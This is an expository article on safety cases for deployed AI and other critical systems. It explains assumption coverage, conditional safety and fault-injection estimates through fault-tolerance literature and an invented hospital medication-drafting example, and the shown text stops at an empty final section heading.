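# Assumption Coverage and Confidence in Safety Cases for Deployed AI Systems

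## What does a safety case claim, and where do its assumptions enter?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The people who want to run a reactor or a railway signalling system write one, a regulator or senior manager reads it, and the decision to operate depends on it. Many authors quote the definition from a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56. ASEMS's *Safety Case*, an entry in the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, gives that definition in full, including the condition that the system be "safe for a given application in a given operating environment".

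Nobody can show that a system is safe everywhere, so whoever writes a safety case makes assumptions about the system's surroundings, how people will behave, and which version of the software is running. If one of these assumptions is false, someone can get hurt even if the tests were honest and the reasoning was valid.

An Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in September 1993 and aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on. It overran the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot died, and two other crew members and 51 passengers suffered serious injuries. The accident appears in the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a US expert committee, because the software had met its specification perfectly. It kept reverse thrust disabled until both landing gears were under compression, which the designers took as the sign of contact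 with the ground. They had assumed that an aircraft without that compression is in the air. On a wet runway in a strong wind, it need not be. (The official inquiry blamed the crew for not aborting the landing, though its recommendations also noted the deficiencies of the software.)

### Where the practice comes from

Industries have mostly adopted safety cases after disasters. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed suit after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this kind of regulation, the regulator sets a goal and the operator must argue that its design meets it. The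 Safety-Critical Systems Club's handbook, *Assurance Case Guidance*, also covers medicine, cars, aviation and defence.

Safety cases are widely used, but it is less clear how well they work. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that critics have found little robust evidence that it is an effective way to regulate, and that industries adopt it largely because it looks sensible. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod also highlighted the danger that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

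AI developers adopted safety cases late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the surge of interest in safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models to 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that this newer work mostly argues for safety at the point of release, on the grounds that no problems were found, whereas older industries build the argument from the first design decision to decommissioning. Habli and colleagues add that the newer work tends to examine a model's capabilities without reference to where the model will be used. This is a large omission, because the definition of a safety case ends in "a given operating environment".

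### The parts, in an invented hospital

Suppose a hospital installs an AI system that reads a patient's record and drafts medication orders. The example is invented, and so are its numbers. The safety case has a top claim, the statement on which the decision to deploy rests: fewer than 1 drafted order in 1,000 harms a patient. It makes four assumptions:

1. The patients resemble those in the tests.
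2. Their records are correct and current.
3. A pharmacist checks every order.
4. The model in use is the version that the developer tested.

The terms used here for the parts of a safety case come from *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Assurance 2.0 is their unusually strict method for writing safety cases. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument is the set of reasoning steps that lead from the evidence to the top claim, each deriving a parent claim from its subclaims. Feakins and colleagues fault one published safety case sketch for an AI model because it bases a claim of no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without an argument connecting the two.

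The hospital's top claim could rest on two subclaims: that fewer than 1 draft in 100 is dangerous to the patient, and that a pharmacist who checks a dangerous draft misses the danger at most 1 time in 10. Multiplying the two gives a rate of harm below 1 in 1,000, provided that a pharmacist does check. That condition is Assumption 3, and it enters the argument as a side-claim, a claim stating the conditions under which one step of the argument is valid. If nobody checks an order, the same evidence supports only a rate below 1 in 100.

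In Assurance 2.0 every step has to be deductive. If *W* is the side-claim, *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the subclaims and *C* is the parent claim, then

(*W* and *S*₁ and … and *S*ₙ) implies *C*.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that if the subclaims only make the parent claim likely, the step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim. The side-claim *W* is logically another subclaim, but they keep it separate because the condition that makes a step valid is easy to overlook among the rest. The writer of the case may support a side-claim with its own argument, or leave it unsupported and label it an assumption. A reader can therefore find the assumptions by following each branch of the argument down to where it ends, which is in evidence, a reference to another case, a doubt that the developers have accepted, or an assumption. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety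 Decisions* (2026), which contains a worked case for an AI coding agent, calls side-claims "warrants".

At the next level down, the hospital has to justify the subclaim that fewer than 1 draft in 100 is dangerous to the patient. Its testers compared each draft with the patient's record but never saw the patients. If a patient has an allergy that nobody wrote down, a draft can be faultless by the record and still be dangerous, which is the Warsaw gap again. The National Research Council distinguishes the specification, which is how software should behave at its interface, from the requirement, which is the effect wanted in the world. It uses domain assumptions to link the two, and Assumption 2 is one such assumption.

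The test report is at the bottom of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Here, the measured claim is that fewer than 1 draft in 100 was dangerous in the tests, judged by the record. The useful claim is that the same will be true on this hospital's wards. Inferring the second claim from the first depends on Assumptions 1 and 4.

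The remaining part is the defeater, a specific reason to think that a claim or a step may be wrong. A nurse might object that pharmacists who have read a thousand good drafts will skim the next one. Her objection casts doubt on the figure of 1 miss in 10, and in Assurance 2.0 the claim counts as unsupported until someone investigates the objection. If she is right, the developers have to change the case, and perhaps the system, or, if the problem is too small to matter, openly accept it as a residual doubt. If she is wrong, they can keep the objection and the answer on file for the next person who has the same worry. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's procedure, likewise tells project teams to keep trying to refute the case for as long as the system is in service.

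### Four kinds of assumption

Assumptions about the **environment** concern the conditions around the system, including other equipment and the data it receives. The National Research Council gives the example of an airborne collision-avoidance system that dependably separates two aircraft closing at less than Mach 1. At Mach 2 the alert may come too late, and if a third aircraft is involved, saving two can endanger the third.

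Some assumptions concern **operation and human behaviour**. For example, a radiotherapy machine avoids overdoses only if the patient lies still and staff put the right patient on the bed. The committee concludes that when safety depends on people acting in a certain way, those people are components of the system, and the evidence should include an estimate of how likely they are to act that way. This applies as much to a hospital pharmacist at the end of a shift as to an airline pilot.

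The usual assumption about the **system itself** is that the deployed version is the one somebody examined. The committee treats a modified system as a new system because a local change can alter parts that nobody touched. In some programming languages, this can happen just because those parts are recompiled.

Assumptions about the **test method** concern the inference from test results to performance in use. One way to justify this inference is through the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in service. Bloomfield and Rushby recall a wartime case in which the inference nearly went wrong. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. It had counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found more per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the counts were accurate but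 covered only aircraft that had survived. The missing aircraft had presumably been hit in the engines, so the engines needed the armour.

The kinds of assumption overlap. The assumption that patients resemble those in the tests partly concerns the hospital's surroundings, but its place in the table depends on its role in the argument, which is to make the test result transferable.

| Assumption | Kind | Step that depends on it | If it is false |
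|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patients resemble those in the tests | Test method | From the test result to the wards | Drafts may be dangerous more often than in the tests |
| 2. Records are correct and current | Environment | From "safe by the record" to "safe for the patient" | A faultless draft can do harm |
| 3. A pharmacist checks every order | Operation and human behaviour | From the two subclaims to the top claim | Dangerous drafts reach patients unchecked |
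| 4. The model in use is the version tested | System itself | From the test result to the wards | The test result belongs to a different system |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the elements of AI safety cases and has a separate category for claims that safety holds only under stated constraints. The National Research Council's reasoning implies that every claim about software belongs in this category, even if nobody has written the constraints down. The Ministry of Defence's ASEMS procedure distinguishes assumptions that stand in for evidence still to come, such as trial results, from those that evidence will never replace. For the second kind, it calls for agreement from people with direct knowledge of the subject early on, before the finished report is reviewed.

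### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

A safety case can contain several percentages that look alike. The hospital's figure of 1 in 1,000 is a failure probability, which describes how the system behaves and is part of the top claim. Engineers often use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen request to act.

Confidence is the probability an assessor gives to the claim being true. If the hospital's assessor is 90% confident in the top claim, she sees a 10% chance that the real rate of harm is 1 in 1,000 or worse, which doesn't mean she expects 10% of orders to harm anyone. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask that every case state both how safe the system is and how sure the assessors are of that. In their aviation example, the claim is that the system fails less than once in a billion hours,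 and an assessor who is 95% confident in it should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) had already described a dependability case in *Confidence* as reasoning that supports a claim "at a particular level of confidence".

Assumption coverage is the probability that an assumption holds. It is distinct from the probability of failure, and it concerns the hospital more than the model. An industrial example from the National Research Council shows the difference. A protection system is allowed to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, on the assumption that the plant will need it at most 10 times a year. That allows about one failure a century. If the plant turns out to need it 200 times a year, the same device may fail every five years, even though its failure probability per demand has not changed. When the assumption proves wrong in this way, the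 committee advises taking the system out of service, or protecting it by other means, until someone has reworked the case.

The wording of an assumption affects both how likely it is to be true and how strong a top claim it can support. "A pharmacist checks every order" becomes false the first time a pharmacist skips one, so in a busy hospital its probability over a year is probably close to zero. "Pharmacists check at least 98 orders in 100" is far more likely to be true, but it supports a weaker top claim. The coverage of this second assumption is the probability that the true rate of checking is at least 98 in 100, not the rate itself.

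*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) reduces assurance to four claims: that the requirements match what the customer intends, that the assumptions correctly describe the world, that the specification satisfies the requirements given the assumptions, and that the implementation satisfies the specification given the assumptions. Testing and proof can strongly support the last two claims without giving any more reason to believe the second. This is why confidence is split into assumption coverage and conditional safety, the probability that the system is safe if the assumptions hold.

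### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about it

These numbers involve two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world itself. Even someone who knew that exactly 1 order in 2,000 does harm could not predict which one. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. The hospital's rate of harm has a definite value, but the assessor does not know it. More testing reduces her uncertainty about the rate, but whether the next order does harm remains a matter of chance.

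A failure probability describes chance, while confidence and assumption coverage describe knowledge. Rushby makes the same distinction about faults. A system either contains a fault or does not, and an assessor can only be more or less sure which, but whether a faulty system fails depends on which demands it happens to meet. He admits in a footnote to "cutting a lot of corners" by combining the two so quickly, since a full treatment has to keep them separate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, regard much of the uncertainty about safety claims as epistemic, and they infer that expert judgment will continue to play an important part. A test log does not contain the probability that its assumptions are true, so somebody has to supply it, and Bloomfield and Rushby want that probability to be justified,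 for example by past experience.

The hospital's assumptions differ in how hard they are to check. A technician with access to both copies of the model can compare them to settle whether the one in use is the version tested. Records involve both sorts of uncertainty: some fraction of them is out of date on any given day, so whether a particular order relies on an outdated record is partly a matter of chance, and the hospital may not know the fraction until it audits a sample. Whether the patients resemble those in the tests is the hardest to check, because someone must first decide which differences between patients matter for the model's performance.

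## How is confidence split into assumption coverage and conditional safety?

The split comes from engineers who wanted computers to keep working when parts of them broke. They relied mainly on redundancy, giving the same job to several units so that the others could carry on if one failed. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, trace this idea to an 1834 article in which Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers", meaning people who did calculations.

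A spare unit helps only if the system detects the failure and switches over. In 1969, Bouricius, Carter and Schneider defined coverage as the probability that the system recovers when a fault occurs. Avižienis and colleagues describe its effect on dependability as drastic. For example, if one switchover in a hundred fails, even a perfect spare can only cut the failure rate to about a hundredth of its original value.

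Recovery can also fail because nobody planned for the kind of fault that occurred. By the 1980s computer scientists could prove that a group of processors would reach agreement as long as no more than a certain number of them were faulty. Babaoglu (1987), in *On the Reliability of Consensus-Based Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing Systems*, pointed out that these proofs guarantee nothing about runs in which more processors fail than the limit allows, although any calculation of the system's reliability has to include those runs.

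David Powell, of the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, named the missing quantity "assumption coverage" in a 1992 paper, *Failure Mode Assumptions and Assumption Coverage*. Freiling and Armknecht, in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, summarise his definition as the probability that a component behaves as the designers assumed, given that it has failed. Assumption coverage measures how often faults are of the kind the designers had in mind, while the older kind of coverage measures how well the recovery mechanism works.

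A system can develop a fault that its designers did not plan for. Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, describes a car in which a computer sends brake commands to the wheels electronically, with no mechanical link. A failing unit sends a command slightly outside the specified timing or voltage. Each wheel's receiver correctly accepts the whole specified range, but also accepts signals slightly outside it, by a margin that varies between receivers. The two left wheels brake, the two right wheels don't, and the car turns. If the designers had assumed that a broken unit goes silent, they would have built no defence against this fault.

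### Deriving the equation

Let *X* stand for everything that a safety case assumes, and let "safe" mean that its top claim is true. Either *X* holds or it doesn't, so there are two ways for the system to be safe, and their probabilities add up:

P(safe) = P(safe and *X*) + P(safe and not *X*).

Rewriting each term as a conditional probability gives

P(safe) = P(safe given *X*) × P(*X*) + P(safe given not *X*) × (1 − P(*X*)).

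The first product is conditional safety multiplied by assumption coverage. The remaining term is the chance that an assumption fails and the system is safe anyway. Powell wrote the equation in this form, with the remaining term as *ε*, in his 2004 lecture slides, *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*. By then he was using "coverage" for the likelihood that any assumption about the system holds, not only assumptions about how failed components behave.

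An assessor of the hospital's AI system for drafting medication orders might give a probability of 0.90 to all four assumptions holding. If they do hold, she gives 0.95 to the claim that fewer than 1 order in 1,000 harms a patient. The probability that the assumptions and the claim all hold is the product, 0.855. The claim could also hold when an assumption fails, which adds between 0 and 0.10, so her total confidence in the claim is between 0.855 and 0.955. She can't narrow this range with her tests, because they were based on the assumptions holding. If pharmacists skip more checks than the safety case allows, for example, the drafts may or may not be good enough to keep harm below 1 order in 1,000.

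So the product is a lower bound on the true probability of safety. The true probability can exceed P(*X*). The hospital's coverage is 0.90, for example, but its true probability of safety could be as high as 0.955. P(*X*) instead limits what the safety case can claim. If the case doesn't address what happens when an assumption fails, it can claim only the product, so even with perfect conditional safety the assessor could claim no more than 0.90. An audit of the patient records might change that limit, but another year of testing the model under the same assumptions wouldn't.

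This is also how to read an inequality on Powell's slides that otherwise looks wrong. The slides state that coverage "sets upper bound on dependability", or *R*_C(*t*) ≤ *R*_X(*t*), where *R*_C(*t*) is the probability that the system works correctly up to time *t* and *R*_X(*t*) is the probability that the assumptions *X* hold up to time *t*. If the designers have proved that the system works whenever *X* holds, then it works at least as often as *X* holds, and sometimes when *X* fails as well, so for the real system the inequality should point the other way. It makes sense as a limit on the dependability that anyone can claim from the proof. Kopetz's similar statement, that assumption coverage limits the dependability of even a perfect fault-tolerant system, needs to be read the same way.

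The remainder can be substantial. Babaoglu studied protocols in which processors exchange messages in rounds until all the healthy ones hold the same values. A six-round protocol guarantees agreement with up to five failures. In one of his examples, eight processors fail but the healthy ones can still agree, because four of the eight fail only in the last round, too late to prevent agreement. In another, six fail, four of them in the first round, and the healthy ones cannot agree if the faulty ones behave as badly as possible. He calculated that, under realistic conditions, the processors have a non-negligible chance of agreeing even with twice as many failures as the protocol is supposed to tolerate.

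Designers can also enlarge the remainder on purpose. Kopetz asks for two lists of faults. The system must tolerate every fault on the first list without any effect on its essential services. The second list contains rare events, such as a burst of interference that briefly stops all communication and more than one computer. For these, the designers prepare what he calls a never-give-up strategy. To claim credit for that strategy, the safety case would need an argument that it works, and that argument would have its own assumptions.

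### Weaker assumptions and harder designs

If one assumption implies another, the second is at least as likely to be true. Powell uses this rule to rank assumptions about how units fail. "No unit fails" is the strongest. "Units fail only by crashing", meaning that a broken unit stops and sends nothing more, is weaker and so has higher coverage. The weakest is "a broken unit may do anything", which can't be false and so has a coverage of 1. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine assumption, though Babaoglu calls it a "nonassumption" because a design based on it doesn't rely on any presumed behaviour. Babaoglu defends it by citing the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, where seemingly minor hardware faults twice disrupted the entire network for several hours. A single corrupted bit in a message was enough, because of how the other machines passed on routing information.

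If the weakest assumption is always true, why does anyone use a stronger one? Because the designer then has less to work with. Kopetz gives the number of units needed to tolerate *k* faulty ones:

- *k* + 1 if broken units go silent, since one survivor is enough.
- 2*k* + 1 if broken units can send wrong values but stay synchronised with the rest, since the healthy ones must outvote them.
- 3*k* + 1 if broken units can do anything, including sending different values to different units.

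A system therefore needs two, three or four units to survive one fault, depending on what its designers are willing to assume. It needs seven to survive two arbitrary faults.

Some assumptions are so weak that the designer's problem has no solution. If nobody assumes a limit on how long messages take, a unit that receives nothing from its neighbour can't tell whether the neighbour has stopped or is only slow. Powell notes that no deterministic method can then guarantee agreement between the units. He plots coverage against solvability, showing that as timing assumptions get weaker, coverage rises and fewer problems are solvable.

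Real designs fall at different points on this scale. GUARDS, a European fault-tolerant computer of the late 1990s for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, came in versions with two, three or four units. In the four-unit version, the designers assumed nothing about how a unit fails. In the three-unit version, each message carried a keyed checksum, so that a faulty unit couldn't tamper with another's message undetected. In the two-unit version, the designers assumed that units fail only by crashing, and added self-checking to make that assumption more likely to be true. Self-checking raises coverage by changing the hardware without changing the assumption.

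Powell also mentions a design that works if at least one of two assumptions holds. Its coverage is P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*), which is never less than the larger of P(*A*) and P(*B*). Suppose a hospital's overdose protection works if either the pharmacist's check or an automatic dose limit works. With invented probabilities of 0.90 for the check, 0.80 for the limit and 0.75 for both, the coverage is 0.95.

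Rewording an assumption can also hide a risk without reducing it. Powell's "irrefutable" way to be certain that the network never fails is to give every unit a private network and count it as part of the unit. There is then no shared network to fail, but a broken cable counts as a broken unit, so the same doubt now applies to the assumption about how many units fail.

### Two units or four

Powell compares several designs to show how much coverage a strong assumption needs before it is worth making. In each design, a unit lasts five years on average and a mission lasts ten hours. His slides show the results as curves. The figures below come from a separate, rough calculation that uses his parameters and treats unit failures as independent.

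Five years is 43,800 hours, so the chance that a given unit fails during a mission is 10 ÷ 43,800, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. Let *p* be the coverage of the crash assumption, which is the probability that a unit's failure is a crash, given that it fails.

A pair of units that relies on the crash assumption can be lost in two ways. Either unit may fail in some way other than crashing, which has a probability of about 2 × 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ × (1 − *p*). Or both may crash, which has a probability of (2.3 × 10⁻⁴)², about 5.2 × 10⁻⁸. Together:

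P(pair fails) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ × (1 − *p*) + 5.2 × 10⁻⁸.

Four units can tolerate one arbitrary fault, so the system is lost only when two of them fail. There are six ways to choose two units out of four, which gives

P(four units fail) ≈ 6 × 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷,

whatever the value of *p*. For three units that rely on the crash assumption, the same reasoning gives about 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ × (1 − *p*) + 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. A single unit on its own would fail in about 228,000 missions out of a billion. The table gives the other designs on the same scale.

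| Coverage of the crash assumption (*p*) | Two units, crashes only | Three units, crashes only | Four units, any one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45,700 | 68,500 | 313 |
| 0.99 | 4,620 | 6,850 | 313 |
| 0.999 | 509 | 685 | 313 |
| 0.9999 | 98 | 68 | 313 |
| 1 | 52 | 0.01 | 313 |

The pair fails less often than the four units only if *p* is above about 0.9994, which means that fewer than 6 in 10,000 unit failures are anything other than a crash. If *p* is lower, the designers would do better to add two more units and drop the assumption. Above that threshold, the four-unit design is worse because it has more units that can fail. Powell concludes that permissive models have higher coverage but "not necessarily higher dependability". The row for 0.9999 supports this, since the four-unit design fails three times as often as the pair even though it assumes nothing about how units fail.

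In the column for three units, the third unit makes the system less safe when *p* is below about 0.9998, even though it makes running out of working units almost impossible. Each added unit is one more chance of a failure that the design can't handle, and this outweighs the benefit of another spare unless nearly all failures are crashes.

Fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and recording what happens, is one way to check whether 0.9994 is realistic. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) connects the results of fault injection to the rate of faults in service. In experiments that Kopetz reports, the ratio of silent to non-silent failures was about 50 to 1 without an error detector and 1,000 to 1 with a local one. These ratios correspond to coverages of about 0.98 and 0.999, both below 0.9994. With an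 independent central detector, the experimenters had seen no non-silent failures. These figures are orders of magnitude for different hardware and concern only the timing of messages, so they can't settle Powell's example, but they suggest that 0.9994 is demanding.

The example fits the general equation if *X* is the statement that every failure during the mission is a crash and that at most one unit fails. The pair's conditional safety is then 1, and its probability of failure is the probability that *X* is false. The calculation gives no credit for safety when *X* is false, since it counts every failure other than a crash as the loss of the system. *p* is easily confused with P(*X*), but *p* applies to each failure and P(*X*) to the whole mission. If *p* is 0.99, P(*X*) is about 0.999995, because in most missions no unit fails and the crash assumption is not tested. A safety case should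 therefore specify whether a coverage figure is per failure or per mission.

### Failing in an unexpected way and failing together

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) later divided assumption coverage into two parts. Failure mode coverage concerns whether failed components behave as the designers assumed. Failure independence coverage concerns whether components fail separately when the designers assumed they would.

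The *p* in Powell's example is a failure mode coverage. The calculation also assumes that units fail independently, since it multiplies their failure probabilities together. Suppose 1 unit failure in 1,000 brings down a second unit, perhaps through a shared power supply. By the same rough arithmetic, this adds about 460 failures per billion missions to the pair, which had 52 at best, and about 910 to the four-unit design, which had 313. Tolerating arbitrary behaviour does not prevent these double failures, and the larger design gains more of them because it has more units that can start one.

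Kopetz regards independence as "the most critical issue" in the design of extremely dependable systems. Two circuits on the same chip share a power supply, a clock and a piece of silicon, so he concludes that the designers can't treat one as an independent check on the other, and must count the whole chip as a single unit that may fail in any way. (Assumptions can also fail together, which is a different problem from components failing together.)

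### Assumptions that must hold for a whole mission

An assumption that holds at take-off may fail before landing. Powell therefore defines *R*_X(*t*) as the probability that the assumptions hold at every moment from the start of a mission until time *t*. He calls this "assumption reliability" and credits the term to Latronico and colleagues.

His illustration has four assumptions: the system has a fixed set of units, units fail only by crashing, at most *k* of them fail, and every message arrives within a stated time. The first is true by definition. He treats the second and third together because both depend on how and when units fail. If message delays are independent of unit failures, the fourth can have its own probability, and the assumption reliability is that probability multiplied by the joint probability of the second and third.

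The assumption that every message arrives in time is less likely to hold on a longer mission, which sends more messages. Its coverage is the probability that one message arrives in time, raised to the power of the number of messages. If one message in a billion is lost or late, coverage is 0.999 for a mission with a million messages and about 0.37 for a mission with a billion on the same network.

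The reliability of a proof's assumptions can vary widely between configurations of the same system. SPIDER is a fault-tolerant architecture for aerospace computers, and its group membership service keeps track of which units are working. The mathematical proof of the service's guarantees assumes a maximum number of faults. In *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees*, Latronico, Miner and Koopman (2004) modelled 12,600 configurations of the system and calculated the probability that this assumption fails during a one-hour mission. The probability ranged from below 10⁻¹¹ to above 10⁻³, a factor of more than a hundred million.

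Kopetz takes one failure in a billion hours as the target for critical systems such as fly-by-wire aircraft. He adds that nobody can test a whole system to that level, so its designers depend on a model and its assumptions. In the worst SPIDER configurations, the chance that the assumption fails is more than a million times that target. A mission might still end well if the assumption fails, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

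The large range also leaves designers room to improve. In most of the cases that Latronico and colleagues examined, a strategy designed for transient faults did better than the existing one, which treated faults as permanent. This is plausibly because a system that permanently excludes a unit after a transient fault uses up its spares. In a later study of similar algorithms, Latronico and Koopman (2005) found that one type of fault usually accounts for most of the probability of failure. An assessor who can identify that type knows which assumption to examine first.

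### Coverage as a frequency and as a belief

Powell defines coverage as the likelihood that an assumption holds in a given "universe (sample set)". Coverage is therefore a frequency. For the crash assumption, it is the fraction of a very large number of missions in which the assumption holds. The uncertainty is aleatoric, and the assumption can hold in one mission and fail in the next.

Other assumptions are either true or false for the whole life of the system. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes an experimental test of a theory about one of them, that a piece of software contains no faults. No fraction of missions corresponds to this assumption, so its coverage is an assessor's degree of belief. The theory puts that belief into the formula for total probability:

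P(fails) = P(fails given fault-free) × P(fault-free) + P(fails given faulty) × P(faulty).

Fault-free software doesn't fail, so the first term is zero and only the second remains.

The two readings give the same answer for a single demand but different answers over a long life. Suppose an assessor believes with a probability of 0.9 that a piece of software is fault-free, and that it fails on 1 demand in 1,000 if it is faulty. Its overall chance of failing on the next demand is 1 in 10,000. A device known to fail at random on 1 demand in 10,000 has the same chance of failing on the next demand, but it has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 demands and practically no chance of surviving 100,000. The software has about a 90% chance of surviving either number, because it will never fail if it has no fault. If it is faulty, it will almost certainly fail within the first 10,000 demands, and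 so will every other copy of it. An operator with a thousand of the random devices can predict roughly how many will fail in a year and keep spares, but an operator with a thousand copies of the software faces a 10% chance that all of them are faulty.

Each demand that the software handles without failing in service should make the assessor somewhat more confident that it has no fault. The 2014 paper lists failure-free operation, such as flight tests, among the possible sources of confidence. By contrast, a long run of crash-only failures gives her a better estimate of *p* but doesn't change *p*.

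Many assumptions involve both readings, because the assessor is unsure of the frequency. Suppose the designers of Powell's pair think that *p* is 0.9999 but admit that it might be 0.99. According to the table, the pair fails in either 98 or 4,620 missions per billion, compared with 313 for the four units. The pair fails less often on average only if the designers are more than 95% sure that *p* is 0.9999. If they are only 90% sure, the four units are the better choice, even though the designers believe that the pair is probably safer.

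Belief in an assumption may not last when the assumption concerns an attacker. Freiling and Armknecht report a discussion in which safety and security specialists compared their assumptions. In safety, the assumptions are usually fixed for a given scenario, engineers can often measure them, and the choice of protective mechanism doesn't affect their coverage. In security, an expert decides what the attacker can do, and that judgement can change overnight. Coverage also depends on the defence, since a strong mechanism may send attackers elsewhere while a weak one lets them through with little effort. There is no stable set of missions over which to measure a frequency, so somebody has to check regularly whether the assumption is still correct.

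## How is the coverage of an assumption measured?

To measure an assumption's coverage, an assessor needs a list of cases in which the assumption could have held or failed, from which to draw a sample. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame. Last month's medication orders are a sampling frame for the assumption that pharmacists check them. No such list exists for the assumption that a company would withdraw a profitable product within a day of learning it was unsafe, if the company has never had to do so.

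If engineers have a sampling frame, they can estimate an assumption's coverage by causing failures in a laboratory or counting violations in service. Sometimes they can design the system so that the assumption is very unlikely to be false. Otherwise, they ask experts to estimate the coverage.

### Causing faults on purpose

Most components fail too rarely to test by waiting for failures. Some flight control systems must have less than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems*, White estimates that demonstrating this in flight would take 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for 21,000 years. Injecting faults avoids the wait, but it only gives the probability that the system copes with a fault once one has occurred. The frequency of faults has to come from another source.

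Arlat and colleagues describe a fault-injection experiment by four sets: the faults, the activations (what the system is doing when a fault occurs), the readouts that the experimenters record, and the measures that they calculate from the readouts. In each run, the experimenters pick one fault and one activation at random. If *n* of the injected faults cause an error, and the system handles *N* of those errors before the run ends, the estimated coverage is *N*/*n*. A run counts as a failure even if the system would have recovered just after it ended, which makes the estimate slightly pessimistic. But an undetected error may still cause a failure later, which makes the estimate optimistic.

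The experimenters applied the method to Delta-4, a European fault-tolerant computer system for factories and businesses. The test network had four computers, each connected through a controller card that was supposed to take its computer off the network if the card developed a fault. The experimenters forced the pins of 86 chips on one card to zero or one, up to three pins at a time, while the network carried different patterns of traffic. The almost 20,000 runs took about five minutes each, or roughly 70 days in total. About 93% of the injected faults caused an error. A run counted as a success if the healthy computers kept exchanging messages correctly.

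The first reported version of the system tolerated 85.02% of the errors and a later one 90.32%. The best version had a card with duplicated circuits that checked each other. It failed to tolerate the error in 18 of the 4,019 runs that caused one, a coverage of 99.55%, with 95% confidence limits of 99.34% and 99.70%. By the published percentages, about 13 of the 18 failures disconnected one healthy computer from the network and about 5 disconnected all three.

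Those limits are only about a third of a percentage point apart, but they lead to very different predictions of reliability. When Arlat and colleagues put 99.55% into a model of the network and optimistically assumed that it survives losing two computers at once, the network's average time to first failure was 2,000 times that of a single computer. Using the confidence limits instead gives a range of 800 to 4,000 times. The experiment did not test the model's other assumptions that nine in ten failures occur in the computers rather than the cards and that the system tolerates all the computer failures.

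#### The weights

A coverage figure is an average over different classes of fault:

*C* = *w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*C*ₖ,

where *C*ᵢ is the coverage for class *i* and *w*ᵢ is that class's share of all faults. White calculates the shares from failure rates, dividing the rate for one component by the total for all of them. His example is an imaginary flight computer with seven processors and 42 links between them. A processor has a fault about once in 91,000 hours and a link about once in 9,100 hours, so 98% of the faults are in the links. An experimenter who injected half of her faults into the processors would have to reweight the results before quoting a coverage for service.

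The hospital could use the same technique on its pharmacists. Its safety case includes the subclaim that a pharmacist who checks a dangerous draft misses the danger at most 1 time in 10. To test it, the hospital could plant dangerous drafts among the real ones and stop them before they reached a patient. Suppose half of the planted drafts are overdoses, of which the pharmacists catch 98%, and half conflict with an allergy, of which they catch 80%. The average is 89%, which narrowly fails. If nine in ten of the model's dangerous drafts are really overdoses, the pharmacists catch about 96% and the subclaim holds comfortably. If nine in ten are allergy conflicts, they catch about 82% and miss nearly twice as many as the safety case allows. The planted drafts can't settle which mix is right. (Pharmacists who know about the test may also read more carefully while it lasts.)

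One remedy is stratified sampling, which means sampling each class separately and applying the weights afterwards. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) addresses how to estimate coverage from such samples. Stratified sampling doesn't supply the weights, however. The Delta-4 experimenters injected mainly intermittent faults because they considered those the most likely, and they listed a correction for the real rates of different faults as work in progress. The 99.55% figure is therefore the coverage for the mix of faults they chose.

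The activations need the same care. Folkesson and Karlsson, in *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, injected faults into a microprocessor while it ran with different input data. Depending on the input, the estimated share of undetected errors could vary by more than five percentage points. By comparison, Delta-4's best version fell short of perfect coverage by less than half a point.

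White expects designers to state and agree on the class of faults at the start. Everything that follows is relative to that list, so a fault that nobody thought of has a weight of zero. In the car that braked only on its left wheels, the faulty signal was only slightly outside its specified timing or voltage. An experimenter who forces pins to a clean zero or one would probably never produce it.

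### Counting violations in service

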